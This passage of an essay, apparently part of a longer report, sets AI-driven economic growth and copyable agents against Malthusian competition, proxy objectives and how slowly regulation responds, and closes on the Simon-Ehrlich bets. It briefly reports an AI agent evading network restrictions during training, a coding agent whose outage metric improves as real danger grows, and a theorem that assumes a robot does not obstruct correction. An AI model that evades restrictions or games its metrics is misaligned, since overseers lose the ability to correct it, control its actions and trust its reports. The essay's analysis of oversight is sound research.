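Earnings per agent fall to the running cost only if there is competition. Hanson noted in 1994 that a family of copies might decide centrally how many to make, to keep its prices up. In the square-root model with A at 200, an owner who controlled every copy would make the most profit by running 100 agents instead of 400. Each would earn 20, twice its running cost. At the original productivity of 100, the owner would have run 25 agents, each also earning 20. A monopoly therefore raises earnings per agent, but productivity growth doesn't raise them further.

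### What competition removes

Copying also changes which kinds of agent exist. Hanson expects most uploads to descend from the few people with the most extreme values, who would work for very little and still be glad to be alive. Investors would look for such people because they are the most likely to repay a loan. After many rounds of copying, the surviving lineages would be those that earn the highest return over the long run. Uploads reluctant to copy themselves would become a shrinking minority, and the share of those who copied recklessly would eventually fall too. Workers would keep only as much leisure as makes them more productive.

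The outcome resembles the degradation result, although nobody has given the agents a faulty objective. An agent that spends part of its income on music has less to spend on copies, so agents that spend nothing on music gradually replace the others. Music survives if it pays for itself, just as a factory that needs clean water for its boilers protects the river as far as the boilers require.

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described how competition could produce a future that was still complex and intelligent but had lost every kind of being that people care about.

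Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, extended the argument to competition in general. When competitors can get ahead by sacrificing something else they value, those who refuse fall behind. Eventually everyone has made the sacrifice and nobody is ahead. In one of Alexander's cases, as Zvi summarises it in *Moloch Hasn't Won*, rats in a permanent Malthusian trap survive only if they do nothing but compete and consume.

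Alexander says that spare resources, physical limits and coordination hold these traps back, and he expects technology to weaken all three. Spare resources matter to the growth objection because growth creates them, and while they last, an agent can keep its music and still cover its costs. Copying uses them up, so how long they last depends on how fast the copies appear.

Zvi replied that real competition is rarely this intense. Most people in Malthusian conditions still had lives outside work, few employers pay only the minimum wage, and many families spend a reasonable amount on housing. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* suggests that Alexander's pessimism depends on an apparent assumption of 100 per cent selfishness, and that 95 per cent could be low enough for kindness to win.

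Both replies fit human history better than they fit copied software. Suppose 99 per cent of agents belong to a generous lineage that gives a little away, so it makes 95 copies for every 100 that a selfish lineage makes. The selfish lineage needs about 180 rounds of copying to grow from 1 per cent of the population to 99 per cent. That takes more than 5,000 years at one round per human generation, during which laws and technology would change many times, but only 15 years at one round a month. The generous lineage could still win if the benefits of generosity outweigh what it gives away, for instance because its members can trust one another and spend less on lawyers and security.

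### Whether people would own what stays scarce

In the square-root model, people can prosper without wages if they own the land. If 100 people own equal shares, each person's rent rises from 10 to 40 a day once productivity has doubled and copying has stopped. That is five times what a person needs to live. But if ten people own all the land, the other 90 have only their wages, which copying holds down to an agent's running cost.

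In 1994, Hanson expected total wealth to rise so much that people with a mix of assets, including shares in firms that lend to uploads, would gain more from those assets than they lost in wages. They could stop working and keep getting richer. If loyal AI systems arrived instead of uploads, he thought there would be hardly any point in working except for pleasure.

This depends on uploads competing for loans, so that investors receive much of what the uploads earn, and on laws that let lenders enforce repayment. People would also have to diversify before wages fell. Hanson suggested letting them trade a fraction of their future wages for shares in a mutual fund, but he feared that many wouldn't and would later ask politicians to fix the mistake. People who own nothing except their ability to work most need to diversify, but they would have the least to invest once lenders expected wages to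 fall.

Owning nearly everything at the start may not be enough to keep the gains either. England's landed aristocrats became less dominant partly because much of the gain from industrialisation went to people who built factories and railways. Today an investor can buy shares in every listed company and still miss the gains from new firms that fund their growth entirely from their own profits.

Suppose newcomers take a tenth of the original owners' share each time the economy doubles. After ten doublings the economy is about 1,000 times larger, and the original owners' share has fallen from 100 per cent to 35 per cent. They are still about 360 times richer than they were. Their wealth keeps growing as long as newcomers take less than half of their share at each doubling. They can easily afford treated water, whose supply can grow with demand. They may still lose the riverbank, because newcomers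 with 65 per cent of the wealth can outbid them for it.

The newcomers could include AI systems that have done exactly what people told them to do. Suppose the factory's founder leaves her shares to a foundation managed by AI systems, with instructions to advance mathematics and reinvest all earnings. The systems do as she asked, but no living person receives the income or can redirect it. If the foundation earns better returns than everyone else, it could come to own much of the economy.

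Growth models can't settle how likely this is. The framework that Trammell and Korinek use divides income between labour and capital, and the foundation's income counts as capital income whether or not any person can ever spend it. The framework also assumes that owners can collect what their property earns. Even if economists could confidently forecast that capital will receive nearly all income, they couldn't infer how much of it will reach people, because that depends on what the AI systems do for their owners and whether courts still enforce property rights.

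### Limiting or taxing the copies

A legal limit on copying would keep earnings up. If the law had held the number of agents at 100 when productivity doubled, each agent would still earn 20. Output would be 4,000 instead of 8,000, but running the agents would also cost much less, so the surplus after running costs would be 3,000 instead of 4,000. Society would give up a quarter of the surplus, and people who do the same work as the agents would earn twice as much.

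The limit would also make permits to run agents a scarce asset, with each earning its holder a profit of 10 a day. An unlicensed copy would make the same profit, so people would have a strong reason to cheat. Hanson expected bans on copying to fail because some country would allow it or people would do it secretly. He also thought that delaying uploads would make their arrival less equal. Computers would keep improving during the delay, so the first few people to be uploaded could fill almost every job with their copies before anyone else had a chance.

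Hanson preferred simply to accept uploads and their copies. If voters forced politicians to act, he thought it would be better to tax uploads and copies, and give the proceeds to people who would otherwise lose out, than to ban them. A tax on land rent has the advantage that landowners can't respond by supplying less land. If 50 people without wages or property each need 8 a day, the tax has to raise 400 a day, which is 40 per cent of the rent in the first row of the table but only 10 per cent in the last. Growth does make it easier to protect these people, provided someone can collect the tax. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2019), Korinek and Stiglitz similarly found that, under plausible conditions, governments could compensate the people who lose out through taxes that don't discourage production.

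The payments help only if copying can't increase the number of recipients. Suppose the government instead pays 2 a day to every agent. An agent can then cover its costs with earnings of 8, so copying continues until there are 625 agents, each with a total income of 10 again. The scheme costs 1,250 a day and leaves no agent better off. Restricting the payments to humans avoids this, but the restriction is hard to defend if uploads are people. Hanson pointed out that, on a per-copy basis, a tax on copies would take money from the poor and give it to the relatively rich.

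Firms could also move their agents to places without such taxes or limits. Bostrom concluded that, in some circumstances, only a globally coordinated policy could stop competition from eliminating what people value. A single world power could set the number of agents and reserve part of the surplus for things that aren't profitable. But Alexander also discusses the nightmare of a single superintelligence that pursues a nonsensical goal at the expense of everything else. If one power can end competition everywhere, nobody outside it will be able to preserve what its objective leaves out.

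A town can tax land, such as a riverbank, without waiting for a world agreement, because firms can't move land abroad overnight as they can software. As long as the agents or their owners need to use the land, the town can collect part of the rent.

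## Whether protective institutions can keep pace

A town that decides to tax the riverbank still has to agree on a rate and collect the money, and the firm's AI keeps working in the meantime. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a result about this kind of delay, using a second version of their model. In the version behind the degradation result, the human chooses one proxy and never changes it. In the second version, the human inspects the world at regular intervals and can give the robot a new proxy, keep the old one or switch the robot off each time.

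If the human knows only that the robot will raise the proxy, the best outcome an off switch can guarantee is no gain, which the human gets by switching the robot off immediately (Proposition 3). If left on, the robot could ruin the river for a trivial rise in output before the first inspection. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which damages the river only to free resources for production.

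### How far an AI can move between corrections

Theorem 3 shows how to choose the proxy for an efficient robot. The human includes the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning the most value added per extra unit of resources, and values them as people do now. Near the starting state, resources that the robot moves from an omitted attribute to an included one then do more good. This holds only within some distance of the start, because sensitivities change as resources move. In the proof, the gain grows in proportion to the distance moved, while the possible error grows with its square.

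Neth's example, in which utility is x + y and a state (x, y) uses 2ˣ + 2ʸ of 20 units of resources, can be extended to show how the time available to intervene depends on the robot's speed. Suppose the human starts at (2, 4), which uses all 20 units and gives a utility of 6. A unit of resources adds four times as much utility when spent on x as when spent on y, so the human makes x the proxy. Utility rises to 6.64 as the robot raises x to 3.32, falls back to 6 when x reaches 4, and ends at 4.25 if nobody intervenes. A robot that raises x by half a unit a month gives the human four months before utility drops below its starting level. A robot ten times as fast gives the human 12 days.

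Proposition 4 states the general rule that people gain at every step if the robot always stays inside the safe neighbourhood between corrections. The robot can move no further in that time than its speed multiplied by the interval, so a robot that moves ten times as fast must be corrected ten times as often.

A larger budget doesn't relax the rule in this example. With 200 units split in the same proportions, x can again rise by only two units before people are back where they started.

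The result depends on several other assumptions. Utility and the resource constraint must be smooth, and each further unit of a good must add no more value than the last and use at least as many resources. Some attributes must be more sensitive than others, since otherwise no choice of proxy is better than the rest. The robot must not obstruct the human's attempts to correct it. The human must also see the whole state of the world and know which attributes matter most in it, which a town council that tests its river twice a year would struggle to do.

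### A diet with 500 gallons of vinegar

People have sometimes corrected a bad proxy almost at once. In the late 1940s the American mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, an efficient method for finding the best solution to problems with linear constraints. He later used it to plan his own diet, measuring how filling a food was by its weight minus the weight of its water. He told his wife to serve whatever the computer chose, starting that night. The first plan included 500 gallons of vinegar, so he removed vinegar from the list of foods. The next plan included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts he gave up and ate a common-sense diet.

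Optimists can point out that the wider history of computing went the same way. People tried the new methods on many problems, kept them where they worked and dropped them where the answers were silly. They still cared about love and justice, even though a computer couldn't calculate them.

But Dantzig's program only gave advice, so he could correct the vinegar mistake before it had any effect. A system with authority to place orders could have had the vinegar delivered before anyone read the plan. The mistake was also absurd enough to spot immediately, whereas a diet short of one vitamin might have taken months to make him ill. Marklund and colleagues' coding agent at the electricity company is harder to oversee on both counts, since it changes live software and the outage figures improve as the danger grows. Dantzig's experience is a good argument for making systems wait for approval, but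 it is little evidence of how well people can correct systems that act without it.

### How long protection has taken

Public institutions correct mistakes much more slowly than Dantzig did. Smog killed thousands of Londoners in December 1952, and Parliament passed the Clean Air Act in 1956. The act allowed councils to restrict smoky fuels one district at a time, and another smog killed hundreds of people in 1962. In the early 1950s, the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit traced Los Angeles smog largely to vehicle exhaust and refineries, but Congress didn't require deep cuts in car emissions until 1970.

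In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone over Antarctica in 1985. In 1987 governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, a treaty limiting CFCs, which took effect in January 1989. The gases stay in the air for decades, so scientists don't expect Antarctic ozone to return to its 1980 level until about 2066.

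Phasing out leaded petrol took far longer. Workers making the lead additive died of poisoning in 1924, but American officials allowed sales to continue. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson published evidence that industry had greatly raised the amount of lead in people's bodies. The EPA ordered the first general cuts to petrol's lead content in 1973. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and Algeria became the last country to stop selling it in 2021.

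The regulatory lag, the time between recognising a harm and enforcing protection against it, depends on which dates count as recognition and enforcement. The table uses one reasonable pair of dates for each case and shows how much an economy would grow during the lag.

| Harm | Dates | Lag | Growth at 3% a year | Growth at 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London smoke | 1952 to 1956 | 4 years | 1.1-fold | 2.9-fold |
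| CFCs | 1974 to 1989 | 15 years | 1.6-fold | 51-fold |
| Lead in American petrol | 1965 to 1996 | 31 years | 2.5-fold | 3,400-fold |

If emissions rose in step with output, a 15-year lag between the first warning and a treaty in force would allow about 19 years' worth of emissions at the starting rate with 3 per cent annual growth, and about 167 years' worth with 30 per cent. Output would grow about 1.6-fold during the lag at 3 per cent. To limit it to the same increase at 30 per cent, governments would have to bring the treaty into force within about 20 months of the first warning.

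Emissions need not rise with output, so these figures are closer to a worst case. But the sample is biased in the opposite direction, because all three harms became famous and eventually led to regulation. It leaves out harms that nobody has regulated yet, since they have no completed lag to measure.

### How fast the economy might grow

Forecasts of AI's effect on growth range from almost nothing to an economy that doubles every two or three years. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) estimates the gain in productivity by multiplying the share of tasks that AI affects by the average saving on each. MIT Sloan reports Acemoglu's estimate that AI will profitably perform only about 5 per cent of tasks within ten years. He puts the productivity gain at no more than 0.66 per cent over the decade, which implies a saving of roughly 13 per cent on each affected task. *Nobel Laureate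 Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives a slightly lower gain of about 0.55 per cent.

This method counts only cheaper ways of doing existing tasks, so it leaves out most of what would happen if AI sped up science. Its results are also sensitive to its inputs. The economists Aghion and Bunel disputed some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and estimated 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times his result.

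Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, allow for much better AI but still expect growth to accelerate slowly. In their model, tasks are weak links in a chain, so plenty of one can't make up for a shortage of another. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3. If cognitive work accounts for a third of the economy and machines become infinitely productive at all of it, output rises by less than a fifth, because the other two-thirds of the work still limits it. With an elasticity of 0.5, output would rise by half, and with 0.75 it would more than triple.

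They then simulate the future in two ways, with preliminary results. If machines keep improving relative to people at the rate seen across American business since 1950, annual growth rises only from 2 per cent to 2.5 per cent by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth reaches nearly 10 per cent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always perform some essential tasks. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) adopts the slower forecast from Jones's related work, while Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040 because it expects automation to arrive earlier.

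*GATE* (2025), by the AI research institute Epoch AI, describes a model in which spending on computing power lets AI do more tasks. The same computing power runs large numbers of "digital workers", who raise output, and part of the extra output pays for more computing. Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that growth in the default simulation exceeds 20 per cent once AI can do 30 per cent of tasks, and exceeds 30 per cent only once it can do 50 to 70 per cent. When they add cautious investors, spillovers that discourage research and workers who can't change jobs, growth is still 12 per cent once AI can do 40 per cent of tasks.

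Part of the gap between the two models comes from the elasticity. GATE's default setting corresponds to about 0.6, twice Jones and Tonetti's value. If machines became infinitely productive at a third of the economy's work, Jones and Tonetti's formula would give an 87 per cent rise in output with GATE's value, but less than 20 per cent with their own. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) also traces most of the disagreement to weak links. However, Potlogea and Ho found that even much stricter bottlenecks usually didn't prevent large accelerations, so the elasticity can't be the whole explanation.

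GATE is a poor guide to whether institutions will be too slow, because it largely leaves institutions out. Its technical paper, *GATE* (2025), lists possible additions to a later version, including rules that restrict the automation of jobs such as judge and lawyer. The default model also predicts growth of 23 per cent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves call extremely unlikely.

### When growth would become explosive

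Economists usually use "explosive growth" to mean growth of about 30 per cent a year. Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically, but automating research alone might not. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) identifies two feedback loops that could sustain an explosion. Advances in one field of research help other fields, and higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if together these loops outweigh the tendency of new ideas to become harder to find. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, where growth becomes infinite.

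The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) doubts that feedback loops will produce explosive growth. It cites research showing that American research productivity halves every 13 years, so research effort must double over that time to keep growth steady. It also objects that models of explosive growth are extremely sensitive to small changes in the returns to investment. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that AI's total cognitive work is growing more than 500 times as fast as humanity's, enough eventually to fit a century of technical progress into less than ten years. Research effort growing that fast could easily offset the decline in research productivity, though faster thinking doesn't by itself speed up experiments or construction.

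Output data so far fit the slower forecasts better. Jones and Tonetti's computer scenario starts with growth of 4.2 per cent a year, about twice the actual American rate. Software, where AI has advanced furthest, already shows signs of bottlenecks. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026) reports a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads.

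Slow growth now doesn't rule out rapid growth later. In Jones and Tonetti's business scenario, the futures with full and incomplete automation look the same for 75 years before growth explodes in one and slows in the other. The table shows, for several of these forecasts, how long institutions would have before the economy grew as much as it does in 15 years at 3 per cent.

| Forecast | Growth a year | Time available |
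|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, past patterns continue to 2075 | 2.5% | 18 years |
| Jones and Tonetti, all sectors like computers by 2040 | 9.6% | 4.8 years |
| GATE with added frictions, 40% of tasks automated | 12% | 3.9 years |
| Explosive growth | 30% | 1.7 years |

If the lowest forecasts are right, institutions could protect omitted goods about as well as they did in the twentieth century. Markus' Academy, summarising a talk by Jones and Tonetti, suggests that a long delay before explosive growth may give humanity time to solve the problem.

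But AI can cause harm before it raises growth. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links slow the benefits of AI while possibly speeding up the risks, since breaking one link damages the whole chain. An AI that is superhuman at software engineering might add little to GDP and still help someone attack the financial system. Growth figures would then be the wrong measure for a regulator deciding when to act.

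### How law has moved since 2025

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it became law in 2024. Its duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The first of these duties will therefore apply more than six and a half years after the proposal. The amendment also bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026, so lawmakers moved faster on harms that were easy to recognise.

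In the United States, states have acted before the federal government. A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with developers registering from November 2026, as WXXI News reported in *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (October 2026). Reporting deadlines like California's help officials notice problems sooner but do not speed up agreement on a remedy.

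At the federal level, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on 29 September 2026 that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, September 2026), so a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty.

Slowing the robot down can also satisfy Proposition 4, and some AI developers now call for something similar. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Reuters, in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (September 2026), reported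 that OpenAI also wanted binding national regulation. The same month, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone, according to NDTV (September 2026).

Trump has rejected the idea of slowing down, and companies that ask for a slowdown may also want rules that burden their competitors. But independent arguments also support one. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that AI capabilities could grow far faster than society can adapt, and urges governments to find out how much AI research is already automated and to develop ways to constrain the pace.

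A company's voluntary actions are better evidence than what it asks of others. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) that an AI agent evaded network restrictions during training on 20 September, and that by 25 September OpenAI had announced a pause in training its most capable models. A company can evidently react within days, but it also decides for itself when to resume.

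### Which steps AI could shorten

The most hopeful reply is that AI speeds up institutions as well as firms. Sensors and software could test a river every minute instead of twice a year. AI could compare thousands of discharge permits, draft a rule overnight and check whether firms obey it. Governments can also move quickly when they have to. In 2020, Britain authorised a covid vaccine less than 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence.

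The ozone case suggests how much faster research might help. Nearly 11 years passed between Molina and Rowland's warning and the discovery of the ozone hole. If AI had cut those years to one, the whole lag would have been under five years, but an economy growing at 30 per cent a year would still grow about 3.4-fold in that time. Institutions have weak links too, and faster research would not have shortened negotiation and ratification, which made up most of the remaining delay.

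Some of those steps are slow for good reasons. People need time to learn about a proposal and argue over it before their agreement means much. Voters in many countries can replace a government only every four or five years, and companies have a right to challenge a rule in court. AI could help a judge read the evidence, but an automatic verdict would remove some of the protection a hearing provides. Some evidence also takes years to gather, since nobody can observe how a pollutant affects a child's development until the child has grown.

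Firms would have the same AI tools as regulators. An AI that can draft rules for a regulator can also search for loopholes for a factory, or produce thousands of pages of objections for officials to answer. If both sides work ten times as fast, the regulator may gain no advantage. Which side benefits more would depend partly on who can afford more computing power, and on whether the government still has reason to answer to the people it is meant to protect.

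Consent can also come in advance. Members of the Montreal Protocol can vote to tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers, without every country having to ratify the change. In 1987 they agreed only to halve their use of the main CFCs, but by 1992 they had voted to end production in rich countries by 1996. A town could similarly pass a law that automatically lowers the firm's discharge limit whenever oxygen in the river falls below a set level.

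Such a rule responds as soon as measurements arrive, but it protects only what its drafters thought to measure. Adding a new group of chemicals to the Montreal Protocol requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Members agreed in 2016 to add HFCs, gases that had replaced CFCs and turned out to warm the climate, and the amendment took effect in 2019. If an attribute the AI's objective omits is also missing from the law's list, protecting it requires this slower amendment process.

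## How past predictions of resource scarcity turned out

Lawmakers can protect a good before it is damaged only if they believe a forecast of the damage. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich forecast that population growth would soon cause mass famine. Instead, food production kept pace with population, as the historian Paul Sabin notes in *Betting the Future of the Planet* (2013). People who trust growth to solve such problems often cite failed forecasts like this one, so it matters why those forecasts failed.

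### The model behind *The Limits to Growth*

The Club of Rome, an international group of business leaders, officials and scientists, commissioned *The Limits to Growth* (1972) from a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The team built a computer model, World3, based on the work of MIT professor Jay Forrester. According to the Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021), the book concluded that growth without regard for environmental costs would lead to sharp declines in food, living standards and eventually population within the 21st century.

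World3 tracks quantities that build up or run down over time, including people, industrial capital (such as factories and machines), farmland, non-renewable resources and long-lasting pollution. Capital grows because factories make the machines for more factories, but production also uses up resources and adds pollution. As resources run down, extracting the rest takes a growing share of capital, which leaves less to replace worn-out machines. Output falls once machines wear out faster than industry replaces them. Farms then get less fertiliser and equipment, food runs short and death rates rise.

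The standard run assumed that people would keep behaving as they had before 1970, and that resources would last 250 years at the 1970 rate of use. Resilience, a website about environmental limits, dates the start of the fall in industrial output to the mid-2020s and the start of the fall in population to the mid-2030s.

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) did not predict that the world would run out of oil or metals by 2000, although critics often say it did. Their claim comes from a table of how long known reserves would last. Reserves that would last s years at today's rate of use last ln(1 + rs)/r years if use grows at a rate r. Known copper reserves would have lasted 36 years at the rate of use at the time, but only 21 years if use grew by 4.6 per cent a year. With the same growth, reserves five times as large would have lasted 48 years. The table showed how quickly exponential growth uses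 up even a much larger stock. The book also did not present its model's "standard run", which ended in collapse, as a forecast, and in some other runs population and capital levelled off without a collapse.

### Why fifty years of data settle little

The economist William Nordhaus argued in *World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data* (1973) that Forrester had not drawn the relationships in his earlier model from data, and that the model left out continuing technological progress and the replacement of scarce resources with plentiful ones. In *Lethal Model 2* (1992), he made similar objections to an updated World3 and estimated that limited resources would slow growth by only a few tenths of a percentage point a year.

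World3's builders had tested better technology, but mostly as one-time improvements. In one run, they cut pollution per unit of output to a quarter of its 1970 level. Output growth of 4 per cent a year would cancel that gain in about 35 years. If pollution per unit instead fell by about 4 per cent every year, total pollution would hold steady for as long as the cuts continued. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether technology keeps improving, and the model's builders had to assume an answer.

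Later researchers compared the model's scenarios with real data. Graham Turner found that the standard run best fit 30 years of data in 2008 and 40 years in 2012, according to *Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2024). *Update to limits to growth* (Herrington, 2021) compared four scenarios with newer data and found that two fit best. Growth stops within about a decade in both, but only one ends in collapse, caused by pollution. In Turner's best-fitting scenario, a shortage of resources caused the collapse.

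The data could not distinguish between these futures because the scenarios had barely diverged. Herrington acknowledges that the differences in fit were rarely big and sometimes insignificant. This is partly because, in World3, the share of capital that extraction needs stays at 5 per cent until 40 per cent of resources are gone, and then rises steeply. The dates below come from a simplified calculation in which resources would last 250 years at the initial rate of use, but use grows at 4 per cent a year.

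| Resources left | Share of industrial capital needed for extraction | Years after the start |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 0 |
| 60% | 5% | 40 |
| 50% | 10% | 45 |
| 40% | 20% | 49 |
| 30% | 50% | 52 |

For the first 40 years, output in this world would look the same as in a world with unlimited resources. Twelve years later, half of all industrial capital would go into extraction. Correctly predicting the first 40 years would show only that a model can reproduce growth, which almost any growth model can do.

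Nebel and colleagues adjusted the model's settings to match the data. The refitted model still collapses in the coming decade, much as in the standard run. But *What the World3 recalibration proves, and the one thing it cannot* notes that they varied 35 settings to fit eight series of data, which makes a close fit less impressive. Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Global Systems Today*, point out that available data can't easily test the model's assumptions about non-renewable resources and persistent pollution, the factors that end growth in the model. Output over the next ten years will be a much better test of the model than output over the last fifty.

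Anyone who predicts that an AI-run economy will ruin a good faces the same problem. If the damage starts only after some threshold, a long run of good years beforehand is weak evidence about whether the threshold exists. People can learn more by measuring the stock directly, as the town could do with its fish or its marsh, than by watching output.

### The bet on five metals

Julian Simon, an American economist, thought that population growth would cause temporary shortages and price rises but eventually make resources cheaper. When a material becomes expensive, people use less of it, look for new supplies, recycle it and invent substitutes. Simon argued that these responses would leave its price lower than before the shortage.

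In 1980 Simon challenged Ehrlich to a bet on the prices of raw materials. Ehrlich could pick any materials whose prices the government didn't control, and any end date more than a year away. He and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and on 29 September 1980 they bought $200 worth of each on paper. If the basket cost more than $1,000 ten years later, adjusted for inflation, Simon would pay them the difference. If it cost less, they would pay him.

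World population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, but all five metals became cheaper after inflation. Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07, which implies that the basket's real price had fallen by 58 per cent. Human Progress' *Luck or insight* puts the fall at 36 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with the cheque.

Some of this happened as Simon expected. Donella Meadows, who co-wrote *The Limits to Growth*, described how copper wires were being replaced by fibre optics and satellites, tin in packaging by aluminium and plastic, and tungsten steel by ceramics. But she also reported the argument that Simon was lucky with the date. An oil shock had pushed up the price of energy, and with it the price of metals that take a lot of energy to produce, so the bet began when prices were near a peak. The price of tin also fell because an international cartel that had been holding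 it up ran out of money in 1985.

Ehrlich later said that metal prices have little to do with environmental quality. This is a fair point, but according to MasterResource, a free-market energy blog, he and his colleagues were eager in 1980 to accept Simon's "astonishing offer before other greedy people jump in."

### Who would have won in other decades

Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill*, reran the bet for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008. Human Progress later repeated the exercise to 2019, but measured price by the hours a blue-collar worker would need to work to buy the basket. It also ran a version that excluded years when the United States was at war, because the original contract was void if the country was at war on the closing date.

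| Rerun | Number of bets | Ehrlich wins | Simon wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiel and colleagues, prices after inflation | 99 | 61.6% | 38.4% |
| Human Progress, prices in hours of work | 110 | 45.8% | 54.2% |
| Human Progress, without war years | 73 | 30.1% | 69.9% |

These percentages are all less reliable than they look. The 99 periods overlap heavily, and a century contains only ten non-overlapping decades. Kiel and colleagues also report that Ehrlich would have gained 12.8 per cent on the average bet, but averages like this exaggerate gains when prices swing. If a price doubles in one decade and halves in the next, it ends where it started, yet the two bets return +100 and −50 per cent, an average gain of 25 per cent. In the third row, Human Progress counts the War on Terror as a war, which excludes years when Chinese demand was pushing up metal prices.

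The result depends more on the measure used than on the decade chosen. According to Human Progress, the basket's price in dollars rose about 30-fold between 1900 and 2019. American consumer prices also rose about 30-fold, so the metals cost roughly as much relative to other goods in 2019 as in 1900. But economic growth raised hourly pay about 236-fold, which cut the working time needed to buy the basket by 87 per cent. If AI drives wages down, metals could become harder for workers to afford even if their prices and the amount in the ground stay the same.

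People who predicted scarcity and people who predicted abundance have both lost other bets on prices. In 2005 the banker Matthew Simmons bet $5,000 that oil would average more than $200 a barrel in 2010, and lost when it averaged $80. An economist who bet in 2000 that the real price of oil would fall from $30 to $25 by 2010 also lost. Simon himself bet in 1996 that timber would become cheaper within five years, and conceded after one. Prices over a few years depend too much on booms, wars and cartels to indicate how much of a resource is left.

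### The bet that Simon declined

A few months after Ehrlich paid Simon, a pessimist won a bet about an unpriced good, the climate. Meadows reported that the climate scientist James Hansen collected $100 from a sceptic because 1990 had turned out to be the warmest year on record.

In May 1995, Simon offered in the *San Francisco Chronicle* to bet against anyone who thought that "any trend pertaining to material human welfare" would get worse. Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider replied with an offer of $1,000 on each of 15 trends, as The Scientist's *Notebook* reported that year. They predicted that over the next ten years:

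- temperatures would rise, along with carbon dioxide, nitrous oxide and low-level ozone in the air, and Asia would emit more sulphur dioxide;
- there would be less fertile cropland, agricultural soil, rice and wheat, and ocean fish per person, and less firewood per person in developing countries;
- tropical forests would shrink and species would die out;
- AIDS deaths would rise, sperm counts would fall, and the gap in wealth between the richest and poorest tenths of humanity would widen.

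Simon refused the offer. He said it was like proposing a bet on Olympic athletes' performances and being offered one on the weather or the state of the track instead. He wanted to bet on direct measures of welfare, such as life expectancy, food prices and fish consumption, including farmed fish.

*Care to Wager Again* (Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak, 2021), as quoted in Bet On It's *Truth Serum*, worked out who would have won each of the 15 bets. By 2004, Ehrlich and Schneider would have won eleven and Simon one, with three too uncertain to call. On the latest data, Ehrlich and Schneider would have won nine and Simon three. But Simon would have won on nearly all the measures he preferred, losing only on skin cancer.

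| Subject | Ehrlich and Schneider's measure, 1994–2004 | Simon's measure over the same years |
|---|---|---|
| Fish | Ocean catch per person fell | Fish eaten per person, including farmed fish, rose 7% |
| Food | Farmland per person fell | Calories per person rose |
| Health | AIDS deaths rose | Life expectancy rose from 66.1 to 68.7 years |

Both men could therefore claim that events had proved them right. Farmed fish have benefited people who want to eat fish, but they do not make up for what people who want wild fish in the sea have lost. In the recommender example, too, total utility recovered while two of its four parts stayed at zero.

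Simon had good reason to reject some of the trends. Less farmland per person can mean that yields have risen, and people burn less firewood when they get electricity. Econlib (2008) also defended his refusal. But his challenge had covered any trend in material welfare, and AIDS deaths surely count as one. He was also poorly placed to dismiss environmental measures as irrelevant. Collins notes in *The Simon-Ehrlich bet* that the *Chronicle* had quoted him as claiming that "every measure of material and environmental welfare" had improved.

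One of his two other reasons was that environmental damage can increase before growing wealth reduces it, a pattern known as the Kuznets curve. AIDS deaths followed that path, peaking in about 2004 and falling by more than two-thirds since. Rising incomes were only part of the cause of the decline, because public programmes and foreign donors paid for most of the treatment in the poorest countries.

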